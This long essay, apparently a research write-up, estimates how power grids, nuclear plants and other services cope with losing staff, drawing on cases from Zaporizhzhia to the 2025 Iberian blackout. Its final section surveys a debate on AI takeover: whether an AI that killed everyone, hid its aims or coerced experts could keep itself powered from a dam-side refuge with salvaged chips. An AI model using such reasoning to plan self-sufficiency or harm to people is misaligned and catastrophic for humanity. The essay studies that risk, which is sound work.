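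The plant kept producing electricity for six months after the takeover. In March 2022 its staff were raising two reactors to about two-thirds of full power after repairs to two power lines, Power Technology reported. Three reactors were running on August 5, when shelling damaged the plant's outside power supply and one of them shut down automatically. On August 25, damage to a power line forced the operators to disconnect the other two from the grid, according to World Nuclear Association's *Ukraine*. By September 11 the plant had stopped producing electricity, and it has not restarted. War damage seems to have stopped the reactors before a lack of staff could, so the case doesn't show how many workers a reactor can lose and still keep running.

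### Looking after six idle reactors

Nuclear fuel gives off heat long after a reactor shuts down, so pumps have to keep cooling it. Cooling the fuel takes fewer people than producing power. Russian rules require at least three people in the control room of a reactor in cold shutdown, and four if the reactor is kept hot to supply steam, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

In May 2023, IAEA inspectors judged that the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant had enough operators for its idle reactors "for now", but it had not followed its maintenance program for many months. The IAEA's *Update 157* attributes this to a smaller maintenance staff, the loss of outside contractors who used to do part of the work, and a lack of spare parts, including critical ones. Russian managers said they had enough people to keep the plant in what they called "self-sufficiency" mode, according to World Nuclear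 News' *Staff levels at Zaporizhzhia in spotlight*.

Two years later the staff were still coping. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025), which covers that summer, found that maintenance was still less thorough than normal. Annual work on the emergency generators was late because some spare parts took so long to buy, but every generator the inspectors saw tested started on time. When the pump on one of the cooling-water wells failed in June, the staff replaced it within about a week. They also dammed a channel to hold water for cooling the plant's transformers.

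Staff numbers at the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant had been fairly stable that year, although recruiting people so close to the front line was hard. In April 2026 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, called the plant "adequately staffed, considering it is in cold shutdown", according to the Kyiv Independent's *Loss of specialists at occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant 'not a major issue'* (2026).

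That judgment is based on incomplete evidence. Security staff sometimes stopped employees from speaking openly to the inspectors, and the inspectors could not enter parts of the turbine halls or, since July 2024, the central warehouse. Neglected equipment can also work for years before it fails. Still, by September 2024, two and a half years after the takeover, the IAEA had found no damage to the nuclear fuel and no release of radioactive material above legal limits.

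The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant's most frequent emergency has been the loss of outside electricity, which it needs to run the cooling pumps. It lost outside power for the ninth time on July 4, 2025, and for the 28th time on November 25, 2026. Military activity has been the main cause. Crews can repair the lines only during local ceasefires, and the IAEA was trying to arrange a ninth ceasefire that November, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026).

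In the November 2026 outage, four of the Zaporizhzhia plant's 19 emergency generators started automatically. Staff then shut down two of them to save fuel and turned off the heating, although the temperature had fallen to freezing. With two generators running, the plant had diesel for more than ten days, according to Report's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026). If nobody had been there to switch off the other two, the fuel would have run out sooner.

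In July 2026 the IAEA condemned the reported killing of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant's chief engineer, a loss that would hardly change the staff numbers (World Nuclear News, *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP*, 2026). The same month, more than two-thirds of the radiation monitoring stations around the plant appeared to have stopped sending data because of damage or power cuts, according to the Arms Control Association's *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant*. The reactors were already shut down, so the staff had time to deal with such problems.

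### One shift at Chernobyl

Russian forces also held the Chernobyl nuclear site from February 24 to March 31, 2022. Its reactors had closed long before, but workers still had to look after the spent fuel and the wreck of the reactor that exploded in 1986. The shift on duty when the soldiers arrived had to live and work at the site for almost four weeks before replacements relieved some of its members.

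Keeping one post filled around the clock takes just over four people working 40-hour weeks. If Chernobyl's posts normally rotated that way, the stranded shift was about a quarter of the usual shift staff, and it kept the site safe for nearly a month. But tired grid operators might have only seconds or minutes to correct a mistake, while Chernobyl's workers would usually have had plenty of time because no reactor was running and the fuel had been cooling for more than 20 years.

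In 2020, New York's grid operators lived at work for twice as long as the Chernobyl crew did, but they had volunteered, and there were enough of them to work ordinary weeks. Chernobyl is closer to what would happen if a disaster caught a control room unprepared. It also shows that a single crew can keep working much longer than its normal shift if it has food and somewhere to sleep.

### Telephone operators in 1918

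The best records of a skilled job losing a third to half of its workers within days are of telephone operators in the 1918 influenza pandemic. Most calls then went through an operator, who connected the lines by hand. Operators sat almost elbow to elbow at their switchboards, so the disease spread quickly among them.

| Place | Operators absent | Effect on service |
|---|---|---|
| Jacksonville, Florida | 34% on October 7, 43% on October 9, 50% on October 10 | The company asked for essential calls only and for experienced volunteers |
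| Philadelphia | 27% (800 people) | Essential calls only; about 1,000 customers cut off |
| New York | 20% by October 15; a third fell ill during the month | Service cut by 15%, pay-phone use by half |
| Delaware | At least 25% by October 3 | "Crippled", according to a local history |

The Jacksonville figures are the most detailed (Associated Press, 2018). On October 7, 64 of the company's 191 operators were sick, and three days later 95 were absent. That was about half the operators, already above the 40% peak that American planners assumed in 2007.

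The other records are sparser. For Philadelphia, *The 1918 Spanish Flu*, a post on a telecommunications forum, quotes the company's newspaper notice. The Delaware figure is from *Telephone Operators Were Essential Workers in 1918*. For New York, *Chiffon Veils to Stop Influenza*, a newspaper report of October 15, puts absences at 20%, while Korn Ferry's *Number Please* reports that more than 2,000 operators, a third of the workforce, got sick that month. Both figures can be true, since not everyone who fell ill in October was absent on the same day.

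The epidemic also increased the number of calls, because people phoned doctors and sick relatives. If half the operators were missing and calls rose by a fifth, each remaining operator would have faced 2.4 times the usual number. The companies rationed service. In Philadelphia, a city official let the telephone company disconnect customers who made unnecessary calls.

Telephone service got worse but did not collapse, largely because each operator handled her own share of the calls. When an operator was missing, callers waited longer, but the exchange kept running. Many calls were also unnecessary.

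The loss of telephone service harmed other services too. In November 1918 operators in St. Paul, Minnesota, went on strike, and local newspapers reported that fewer than a third of the city's new influenza cases were reaching the health department.

A modern telephone network would not fail in this way, because machines have replaced switchboard operators. It would depend on far fewer people, mostly technicians and engineers, who would be harder to replace with volunteers. The fall in coal shipments to New York City in 1918 is harder to interpret without knowing how many miners and train crews were absent.

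### Deaths spread over years

HIV killed many working-age adults in southern Africa, but it killed them slowly, because people live about ten years on average after infection without treatment. Anglo American, one of the region's largest mining companies, estimated in the early 2000s that more than a fifth of its workers there were infected.

If 2,300 of a mine's 10,000 workers had been infected at different times over the previous decade, about 230 would die each year, or four or five a week. The mine would lose experience and pay more for training and medical care, but it could hire replacements while other experts were still alive to teach them. A line worker takes three or four years to qualify, which is fast enough when the deaths are spread over a decade but far too slow if a pandemic kills 2,300 people in two months.

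Employers also had time to reduce the losses. Anglo American began offering its workers free antiretroviral treatment in 2002. Eskom, South Africa's state electricity company, faced the same HIV epidemic and could recruit and train replacements over many years. The country had rotating blackouts in 2007 and 2008, but most accounts attribute them to a shortage of power plants and problems with coal supply, not to deaths among Eskom's staff.

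### Staying away out of fear

The Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016 reduced Liberia's farm output by far more than its share of people killed. The outbreak killed 11,310 people in total, according to Wormuth and colleagues, or about one in 2,000 people in the three countries it hit hardest. Liberia's rice yields fell by 12%, and Mulhall and colleagues attribute most of that loss to fear.

Rice yields are an indirect measure of missing workers because they also depend on weather, seed and markets. Small farms often rely on groups of neighbors at planting and harvest, so a few people too frightened to come can delay the work for everyone. A utility whose staff had the same fear might bring them back with protective equipment, high pay or safe housing.

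### A few missing air traffic controllers

During the US government shutdown of 2018–2019, air traffic controllers had to work without pay. On January 25, 2019, the 35th day of the shutdown, about ten of them were absent from two regional centers in Virginia and Florida. The Federal Aviation Administration briefly stopped flights into New York's LaGuardia Airport, and delays spread along the East Coast. Political leaders agreed that day to end the shutdown.

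The United States had more than 10,000 controllers, and fewer than one in a thousand of them were missing from those two centers. Their absence mattered because controllers qualify for particular sections of airspace, so a controller in Denver cannot simply take over a sector in Virginia. Many centers were also already short of staff and could absorb few absences. This is the clearest real example of a failure threshold, and it depended much more on where people were missing than on how many.

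The longer shutdown of 2025 caused similar problems. On October 6 the control tower in Burbank, California, had no controllers for several hours, and a regional facility in San Diego handled its traffic remotely. In November the FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports, initially by 4%.

In both years, officials reduced air traffic before it became unsafe, which left less work for the remaining controllers. Cutting off customers does not reduce a grid operator's work.

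### How close these cases come

| Case | Workers lost or absent | Speed | What suffered | What kept going, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaporizhzhia | 61% of staff; 86% of Ukrainian-licensed operators | Two to four years | Maintenance; power production, mainly because of war damage | Cooling, with staff and supplies from Russia |
| Chernobyl | About three-quarters of shift staff | Immediate, for almost four weeks | Rest and shift changes | Basic safety, because no reactor was running |
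| Telephones, 1918 | 20% to 50% of operators | Days | Nonurgent calls | Urgent calls, through rationing |
| HIV in mining | More than a fifth infected; perhaps 2% dying each year | A decade or more | Costs and experience | Production, through hiring and later treatment |
| Ebola in Liberia | Unknown | Months | 12% of rice yields | Most farming, since few people were infected |
| Air traffic control, 2019 | About ten people | One day | Flights into one airport, delays at others | Most flights, at a slower pace |

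The Zaporizhzhia and Chernobyl percentages are for one site each, and the Chernobyl one is an estimate from normal working hours.

Most of these places had outside help, replacement staff or a way to stop work safely. Zaporizhzhia had all three, since Russia supplied people and parts and the reactors could stay shut down. In an extreme pandemic there might be nobody to send. None of the cases combined high, rapid mortality with worldwide reach. The 1918 influenza spread worldwide but killed a small share of the people it infected. HIV was nearly always fatal without treatment, but it took years to kill.

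Safe shutdown is also less useful for computing than for nuclear safety. If every nuclear plant that lost 60% of its staff shut down as Zaporizhzhia did, the reactors might stay safe for years, but they would supply no electricity to data centers.

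## Engineering estimates for a power grid without operators

Somebody stayed at work in all of those places. If every control room and power plant emptied at once, the lights would stay on for a while because automatic controls make the second-by-second adjustments a grid needs. Published estimates of how long the power could last range from about a day to several months, largely because some are for a single power plant and others are for a whole grid.

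### What the automatic controls can do

The large generators on a grid turn in step, and their spinning parts store a few seconds' worth of output. When supply falls short, the generators use up some of that stored energy and slow down, so the frequency drops. It initially changes at the rate

df/dt = −f₀ × ΔP / (2H),

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing share of generation, and H is the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply full output. With H at 4 seconds, a typical value, suddenly losing 5% of generation on a 60-hertz grid lowers the frequency by 0.375 hertz per second. Without any response, it would reach 59.4 hertz in 1.6 seconds.

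When the grid's frequency falls, governors, the speed controls on the generators, respond within seconds by letting more steam, water or gas into the turbines. Automatic generation control then brings the frequency back to normal over several minutes. Both can use only plants already running below full output. Someone has to decide to start another plant, and most large plants need a crew to start them. If the frequency keeps falling, relays cut off blocks of customers. Finally, the generators trip, or disconnect automatically to avoid damage.

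The Texas grid came close to collapse in February 2021. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse* (Crump, 2022) reports that the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes, and that relays would have begun disconnecting power plants after nine. Operators prevented a collapse by ordering utilities to cut off more customers, an order nobody would have given if the control room had been empty.

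### How long each kind of plant might run

The most detailed published estimate comes from The Straight Dope, a newspaper column. A reader asked how long he would have electricity after zombies took over. SDStaff Una, a contributor who had spent many months in power plant control rooms, answered seriously after consulting other experts, including two nuclear plant operators. The table gives Una's figures for coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants. The wind and solar times are rougher guesses based on how the equipment works.

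| Plant | Time it might run alone | What would probably stop it | Fuel on hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours | An unanswered alarm or empty bunkers | 45–60 days in the yard, 8–24 hours in the bunkers |
| Gas, simple turbine | Up to about 3 days | Falling pipeline pressure | Little or none |
| Gas, combined cycle | 1–2 days | A fault in the steam system, or falling pressure | Little or none |
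| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A grid disturbance or a fault that needs an operator | More than a year when freshly refueled |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | An equipment fault | Weeks or months of water |
| Wind | Days to months per turbine | A fault that needs a reset, or a dead grid | None needed |
| Solar with batteries | Months | A failed inverter or, at most sites, a dead grid | None needed |

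Coal plants need the most attention. Bulldozers push coal from the yard onto a conveyor that fills the bunkers, so the plant can't use the coal in the yard without a driver. It might start losing power after two to four hours. Una also reports that operators must respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. Between four and 18 such alarms would go unanswered in 12 to 18 hours, so the estimate assumes most of them would not stop the plant.

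A simple gas turbine works much like a jet engine and has few moving parts. Una worked at a plant where such turbines ran essentially unattended for three days at a time, though somebody still lowered the output at night and raised it in the morning. Combined-cycle plants use the turbine's exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, so they have more equipment that can fail. Both types depend on gas pipelines, and the experts Una asked thought most pipelines would keep their pressure for only one to three days without people.

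Nuclear plants have enough fuel for much longer, but nobody has tested how long one would run alone. US rules require a licensed operator at the controls of any running reactor. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI and technology, claimed in an online discussion that nuclear and hydroelectric plants can run autonomously for weeks or months, but gave no source. The operators Una consulted thought a reactor might last a few days to a week.

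The shorter estimate seems more likely for the most common type of reactor. As its fuel burns, operators maintain its output by diluting the boron in the cooling water. If they stopped, the water would slowly cool and the output would eventually decline. A disturbance on the grid could shut the reactor down much sooner, and nobody would be there to restart it.

Branwen's claim is more plausible for dams. An electrician at a hydroelectric utility in the US Northwest, writing on SurvivalBlog early in the COVID-19 pandemic, thought generators would probably be fine for a week or two and possibly for months. Most powerhouses there have nobody on site except for maintenance or trouble calls. However, a system operator who may be hundreds of miles away still controls their output, so they are not examples of unattended operation.

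Wind farms and solar plants also usually run without anyone on site. Solar panels can last for decades, but the inverters that convert their output to alternating current fail sooner. Most inverters switch off for safety when the grid goes dead. A solar plant could keep supplying power after a blackout only if its batteries and inverters could form a small grid by themselves.

### Why the grid would fail before its plants

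For the United States and Canada as a whole, Una guessed that scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours and that much of the grid would be unstable within 12. After 24 hours, most of both countries would be without power, except for a few rural areas near dams.

This is shorter than most single plants might last, and a simple model shows why. Suppose a grid has 100 equal plants that trip at random after running unattended for an average of one week, and that it can lose 7% of them before the rest cannot meet demand. The shortage would begin after about 12 hours, with 93 plants still running. If the plants ran for an average of 30 days, it would begin after a little over two days.

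A shortage could cause only a partial blackout. If relays disconnected enough customers to cut demand by 30%, the plants in the first example could meet the rest for about three days. A data center might be among the customers cut off.

Real plants also don't fail independently, because when one trips, its share of the power moves to other lines and can overload them. In the North American blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants shut down, most of them within minutes. Solar output falls every evening, and somebody has to make sure other plants are ready to replace it.

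Una wrote when coal supplied 51% of US electricity. Coal now supplies less than a fifth and gas about two-fifths, so a similar estimate today would depend more on pipeline pressure and less on the coal in plants' bunkers. It seems reasonable to expect a large grid with a mix of plants to run for one to three days, though bad weather could shorten that to hours. Quebec and Norway, which get most of their electricity from dams, might keep some power for longer.

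### What would happen to demand

Branwen argues that infrastructure would last longer without people because nobody would be using it. But demand would fall unevenly. Many factories would stop as machines jammed or ran out of materials, while thermostats would keep running heaters and air conditioners, and lights left on would stay on.

Lower demand would leave the grid with more spare generation. But lightly loaded power lines raise the voltage, as grid operators found during the COVID-19 lockdowns. If the voltage goes too high, generators disconnect automatically to prevent damage.

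High voltage caused the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025. Power and voltage had started to oscillate around noon. Operators stopped the oscillations by switching on more lines and reducing exports to France, but these steps also raised the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation by the association of European grid operators, describes what followed.

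At 12:32:57 a fault near Granada disconnected 355 megawatts of generation. More solar and wind plants tripped over the next 21 seconds. The grid lost equipment that had been holding the voltage down, so the voltage rose further and tripped more plants. Relays cut off customers automatically but could not stop the collapse. By 12:33:24 the whole system was down. Spain had lost 15 gigawatts, about 60% of its demand, in five seconds, according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez announces that "almost 50% of the national electricity supply* (2025), a government statement.

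Spain had coils called shunt reactors that could lower the voltage, but operators had to connect them manually. About 58% of that capacity was in use at 12:32, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* concludes that many interacting factors caused the collapse, which happened with operators on duty. If demand fell while the control room was empty, nobody would connect more reactors.

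Two other large blackouts that year also began with a single fault. In February, faulty protection equipment disconnected a power line in Chile, which left more than 90% of the population without power. In October, a substation fire caused outages across Brazil that lasted up to two and a half hours. Crews usually restore power within hours of such faults, but without crews it might never come back.

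### Restarting a dead grid

A dead grid needs a black start because most plants cannot run their pumps, fans and controls without outside electricity. *A Black Start Strategy for Hydrogen-integrated Renewable Grids with Energy Storage Systems* (2025) divides the recovery into three stages. Black-start plants, which can start without outside electricity, first supply power to other generators. Operators then reconnect the network and finally restore the remaining customers. If they connect too many customers at once, the frequency falls and the grid can collapse again.

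*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) explains that Spain restored power by using connections to neighboring countries first and then black-start plants. A power line from France was live again 11 minutes after the collapse, and one from Morocco followed 20 minutes later. By 3:30 p.m. Spain had eight separate islands of supply, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025).

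Portugal had to restart its grid with its own plants because Spain, its only neighbor on the grid, had also lost power. Its first black-start plant was running at 4:11 p.m. Spanish time, more than three and a half hours after the collapse. The second followed at 5:26 p.m., and a power line from Spain helped from 6:36 p.m. Portugal's whole transmission grid had power again shortly after midnight. In Spain, every transmission substation had power by 4 a.m., and 99.95% of demand was back by 7 a.m., according to Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator.

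Even with full crews, some black-start plants failed to start and some companies had trouble communicating during the restart, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. All four running reactors had tripped automatically when the frequency fell, according to the *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026) by CSN, Spain's nuclear regulator. Diesel generators then powered their cooling systems for the five to 15 hours it took for outside electricity to return.

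Crews often had to repeat steps because their procedures assumed a local outage, with power still available nearby. At the Trillo nuclear plant, outside power returned at 2:03 p.m. but failed four more times before it was secure at 8:28 p.m. The Almaraz plant lost its supply from one hydroelectric station at 1:55 p.m. and had to draw power from another. One of Trillo's diesel generators also failed to start, but a backup started automatically.

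Spain's nuclear regulator, CSN, found that the plants had filled every required post, although some had trouble reaching staff for the next shift. CSN's inspectors at Almaraz did not regain telephone contact with the regulator's emergency room until 9:35 p.m. After a pandemic that killed most of the workforce, the plants might have no one to take over the next shift.

If everyone had died, a power grid would probably not recover from its first total blackout, although a few isolated sites might still have power. Neighboring countries would have no power to send, and nobody would start the black-start plants, which can start without outside power, or operate the switches that connect them to customers. Some of this work could be automated, but today's procedures rely on people to notice when a step has failed and try another route.

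### How a long blackout hinders recovery

Survivors would have to begin restarting the grid quickly, before backup power runs out. According to Crump, most telecommunications sites have batteries that last four to eight hours, and important ones often have generators with enough fuel for another day or two. Substations also use batteries to power their relays and remotely operated switches. Once those batteries are empty, crews have to bring generators to the substations and operate equipment by hand.

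In a 2011 study for the German parliament, Petermann and colleagues examined the effects of a long blackout. They interviewed experts and worked through what would happen to each essential service, but had no budget for a computer model. Landline phones would fail at once or within hours. Mobile networks would be overloaded and then lose power, while some government networks might last a few days.

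The country would have plenty of stored fuel but could not easily distribute it, since filling stations need electricity for their pumps. Private car use would fall sharply after the first 24 hours. Diesel locomotives could still haul supplies, but stopped electric trains would block the tracks.

Most water pumps would stop almost immediately, and buildings on high ground would lose their supply first. Germany has 5,200 emergency wells that could provide an average of 15 liters per person a day, about a tenth of normal use. In Texas, large cities must store enough water for roughly two days, and Crump thinks backup generators might extend the supply to three or four.

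Any crew trying to restart the grid would face the same shortages. Workers would struggle to call the control room, buy fuel or find drinking water. Gas plants could not restart if the pipeline's compressors had no electricity. Even workers who reached a valve or pumping station might not know how to operate it, because a computer normally does this. Petermann and colleagues considered most predictions beyond the first week impossible, so their study is better evidence about the first few days than about the following months.

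### If a tenth of the staff remained

With a tenth of the staff alive, a grid might avoid a total blackout if the survivors shrank it in time. New York's pool of about 35 control-room operators would fall to three or four. Four people each working 84 hours a week could fill two of the usual seven seats around the clock. They might manage a few plants and the lines that connect them, but not the state's whole grid.

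Una's column also covers a slower disaster in which utilities have time to prepare. Operators would divide the grid into islands so that one failed plant could not bring down the others, and they would cut off areas with few survivors. Plant staff would turn off alarms that might cause unnecessary shutdowns and ignore many safety and pollution rules. These steps would keep power on but cause more accidents and wear on equipment.

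The choice of plants would then depend mainly on fuel. Gas plants would be a poor choice because many people have to maintain the wells and pipelines. Una estimates that a coal plant could stretch a normal stockpile to six months or more by running at no more than about a quarter to a third of full output. Stocks can be much lower than normal, as they were at many American plants in 2005. A few coal plants are next to a mine and could run for years if enough miners survived.

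Nuclear plants could run for perhaps a year or more before refueling. Una doubts that the plants could refuel after losing 90% of the country's nuclear technicians and engineers, and the industry has a similar concern about its refueling contractors. Survivors would also need working emergency generators to cool the reactors after a shutdown.

Hydroelectric plants would be the best choice where rivers and dams allow. The electrician on SurvivalBlog expected them to keep producing power with three-quarters of their crew out sick. But he assumed the absent workers would soon return, and warned that generators could eventually go offline one by one for lack of parts.

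### Storms, trees and spare parts

Storm damage would probably be the first serious problem for a grid that kept running after the initial loss of staff. In the earlier repair example, a utility with ten of its 100 crews left would fall another 70 faults behind each week and reach its limit of 500 open faults in about seven weeks. To keep up, the ten crews would have to reduce the network to about an eighth of its size, assuming faults fell in proportion. Even then, one hurricane could cause more damage than they could repair in a year.

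Trees would become a bigger threat over several growing seasons. Utilities trim them every few years to keep branches away from power lines. Italy's national blackout in September 2003, which affected about 56 million people, began when a line touched a tree, and similar contacts had helped cause the North American blackout six weeks earlier. Survivors could concentrate on the few lines they still used, but clearing even those would take fuel, vehicles and people who can work safely near high voltage.

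The electrician said much substation equipment can go for years without major maintenance. Control electronics are more of a concern because technicians usually replace failed circuit cards instead of repairing them. His utility's spares typically covered a few months of occasional breakdowns. Survivors could take compatible cards from idle plants, but older plants often have equipment of different makes. He expected bearing oil to remain usable for several months if earlier maintenance had been on schedule.

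Large transformers are harder to replace. New ones take two to four years to arrive even when factories are fully staffed, and after mass death the factories might not reopen. A transformer can weigh hundreds of tons, so moving one from a closed power plant would take cranes and special vehicles. Many are custom-made for one site, so a transformer that was moved might not have the right voltage for its new location.

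Large transformers rarely fail. If 1% fail each year and a small grid depends on two, the chance that both last ten years is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. A grid that needs 100 would expect one failure a year. The wait for new transformers would therefore matter much more to a national grid than to a small one, which might run out of circuit cards or trained staff first.

### A small island of supply

The survivors' best hope of keeping some computers running might be one dam, one power line and a small data center nearby. If this isolated system needed two plant operators and one dispatcher on duty at all times, nine people working 56-hour weeks could fill those posts. Another 16 for repairs and computer work would bring the total to 25. If a random tenth of workers survived, an original workforce of 250 could supply those 25, provided that the survivors had the right skills.

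The staff could make the island easier to run by keeping demand steady. They could leave spare generators idle for parts and switch off servers when the river was low. But each generator would supply a larger share of the power than on a national grid, so losing one would cause a much larger drop in frequency. The island would also need a generator capable of a black start, which means restarting without outside help, because there would be no neighboring grid to restart it. Digital Substation reports that ENTSO-E's panel wants mandatory black-start tests every three years and after major changes to certain control or protection systems. A small crew would need to keep testing its equipment too.

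A separate grid can survive a collapse elsewhere. The Canary Islands, which have no electrical connection to mainland Spain, kept their power when the mainland grid collapsed in April 2025. Some of their phone services still failed for hours because the networks depended on the mainland. A data center beside a working dam could keep computing but might lose its outside connections.

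## The argument over whether an AI would outlast the people who run its hardware

Running one dam, one power line and a small data center might take about 25 people. An AI that had killed everyone would have to do their jobs itself, and writers on AI risk disagree about whether it could. They argue mostly in blog posts and comment threads and seldom cite engineering evidence, so their claims need checking against what is known about power grids, chip factories and data centers.

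### The claim that killing everyone would be suicide

Yudkowsky's 2022 remark about everyone dropping dead in the same second was a warning about how completely people could lose a conflict with a powerful AI. AI Impacts replied that both sides can lose a conflict. If the deaths happened in something like today's economy, the AI would soon lose its hardware too. The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems need electricity and chips, and people currently provide both.
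2. Some of the knowledge needed to make chips exists only in engineers' heads.
3. An AI cannot be confident that it could do all this work until it has tried.
4. It could not try without a high risk that people would notice.
5. It has long-term goals, which it can pursue only if it keeps running.

An AI that killed everyone before it could support itself would therefore be gambling with its own goals.

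The evidence that an AI would depend on people for electricity is fairly strong, since a large grid would probably fail within one to three days of losing its staff. AI Impacts gives more space to chips, which it expects to last five to seven years, but chip wear matters only to an AI that has already secured a power supply. The loss of workers' unwritten knowledge would be a serious obstacle to making new chips and a smaller one to using existing ones. Microsoft's undersea servers ran for two years without repairs, although they had power and monitoring from land.

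AI Impacts considers whether a very capable AI could work everything out by itself. It might, but it would be risking its future on skills it had never used. Robots with hands as good as a person's would reduce that risk but not remove it, because people still have to learn each trade. The AI could practice first, but people would notice it making chips or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. It could also coerce or persuade the experts it needed, but they work all over the world, and AI Impacts thinks winning over all of them would be much harder than winning over a small group of the AI's choosing.

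The premise about practice looks weaker if companies give AI that practice on purpose. In the debate with Lee, Cotra expects companies to train AI systems to do the work of chip technicians because it would be profitable. Rodriguez, a podcast host, describes a guest's vision of car factories converted to make robots, with superintelligent AI controlling the machines or coaching unskilled workers by phone. The guest expected enormous economic and military pressure to do this. People would know that the AI was learning these skills, because they would be paying for it. For now, however, few data center operators would let an AI reconfigure their equipment.

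Some readers of the AI Impacts article objected that an AI able to kill everyone in a second could also foresee a power cut, and would have made itself independent first. Yudkowsky is closer to this view, as he thinks a superintelligence could build its own infrastructure faster than people imagine, perhaps with microscopic machines that copy themselves. His co-author Nate Soares describes a similar sequence in The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), in which AIs that think 10,000 times faster than people build their own infrastructure and technology. The host, Nate Hagens, replied that they would still need electricity.

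If the AI becomes independent before anyone dies, the AI Impacts argument does not apply. Whether it could do so quickly is disputed. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* finds a tension in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. They write that nobody, however clever, could predict the specific results of natural selection, yet they expect an AI to design new life forms and self-replicating factories rapidly. Physical experiments also take time, and an engineer who thought 10,000 times faster would still wait three months for a wafer to come out of a fab.

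### How soon the power would fail

Another reader of the AI Impacts article agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days, and thought the interesting question was how many. Nikola Jurkovic and Gwern Branwen argued about this online in 2024.

Jurkovic, who writes about AI risk, held that an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity. To survive, it would first need people under its control, robots, or something more exotic to maintain its hardware. He expected an AI takeover to come only after hundreds of thousands of robots as capable as people were working in factories, or after AI had invented a substitute for such robots. That would give people a chance to prevent a takeover, for example by limiting the number or abilities of robots.

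Branwen objected to the word "soon". Besides his claim about nuclear plants and dams, he wrote that solar panels and radioisotope generators could run indefinitely. He also thought the AI could run much of the grid remotely and shut down the rest in an orderly way. Even if the grid failed, he argued, the AI would need only one working site to rebuild from, such as a data center Amazon had connected directly to a nuclear plant. He did not think an AI would prefer this course, and compared it to chemotherapy, which nobody wants but some people need.

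Jurkovic then conceded that the power might last for months, which was probably too long for a whole grid. It is also doubtful for the nuclear example, because a reactor can shut down when the surrounding grid fails, as all four running Spanish reactors did in April 2025. Radioisotope generators, which power some spacecraft, typically produce a few hundred watts at most, while a server with eight AI chips can use several thousand. Branwen's case is much stronger for dams and for solar plants with batteries.

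Remote control could make the grid last longer, since operators already do much of their work on computers. But software cannot drive a bulldozer at a coal plant or replace a broken switch. In the earlier repair example, a grid with perfect control but no repair crews would reach its limit of open faults in just over six weeks.

Much of the disagreement is about how much computing has to survive. Nearly every data center could shut down within days while one beside a dam kept running. The computing industry would be gone, but that one data center might be enough for an AI that needed only somewhere to run.

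Such a refuge would be useful only if the AI could eventually expand from it. Jurkovic said that even if he were uploaded into a computer and controlled 10,000 robots, he would struggle to survive more than a few years and eventually make new GPUs. Branwen asked why so many robots would all break beyond repair. He added that the AI would not need new GPUs for a long time, because it would inherit every chip on Earth.

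Another participant expected AI research to be moving so fast by then that the AI would need only weeks or months to design whatever it lacked. A critic replied that a few robots would not be enough, because chip factories also depend on suppliers of materials such as very pure water and silicon.

The estimate of weeks or months also assumes that the AI would keep most of its computing power. If the research would take a month with all of the world's AI chips, and progress is proportional to the number of chips running, it would take more than eight years in a refuge with 1% of them. The AI would also struggle to train large models there without anyone to replace failed servers.

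### Salvaged chips, solar panels and robots

In 2025, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defended an even smaller refuge in the comments on one of his essays. A commenter had argued that robots and chips depend so heavily on modern industry that they would stop working within weeks or months of its collapse.

Byrnes asked the commenter to imagine that everyone had died except one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remotely controlled robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself, and the robots can repair each other and build more. Byrnes wrote that solar panels last 30 years and that GPUs reportedly last for decades. He asked what exactly would break within weeks or months.

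The commenter replied that the grid would collapse within days and that the AI would lose power within two weeks, citing two Reddit comments, one from a forum about surviving zombies. Byrnes pointed out that the AI in his example did not use the grid. The commenter had missed this, and then agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

That agreement depends heavily on assuming the AI fits on one chip. Byrnes expects future AI to need far less computing than today's. The commenter also expected AI to become more efficient, but thought the first systems able to transform the economy would need more computing than Byrnes assumed. Operators now run each copy of a large model on one or more servers, which makes it much harder to keep a copy going with salvaged parts.

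The time needed to rebuild matters as much. Earlier in the exchange, the commenter guessed that AIs that had not automated the economy first would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots. An AI's chips would be wearing out during that time, though Byrnes thought it would have as much time as it needed. He estimated that data centers contain hundreds of millions of usable GPUs. The table starts with 100 million and compares the 9% annual failure rate discussed earlier with an invented rate of 2% for chips that are switched off most of the time.

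| Years after production stops | Working chips at 9% failures a year | Working chips at 2% failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.9 million | 55 million |
| 100 | 8,000 | 13 million |
| 300 | None | 230,000 |

If rebuilding took 30 years, the AI would have plenty of chips at either rate. If it took 300 years, whether it had enough would depend on how long chips last in storage. Branwen believes chips work for several decades, and longer if they are not in use, but nobody has stored today's AI chips long enough to check. The servers also contain power supplies, fans and other parts that can fail before the chips do.

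Byrnes also thinks that a minimal chip industry could be far simpler than today's, which companies have optimized for cost. An AI could, for example, print chips using electron beams, with machines that are much slower than ASML's but easier to build. He may be right about the machines, since cost would matter less to an AI with no competitors. But making chips would still require very pure materials and accuracy across a long series of steps, and Byrnes accepts that the AI would need a long time before it could run such an industry.

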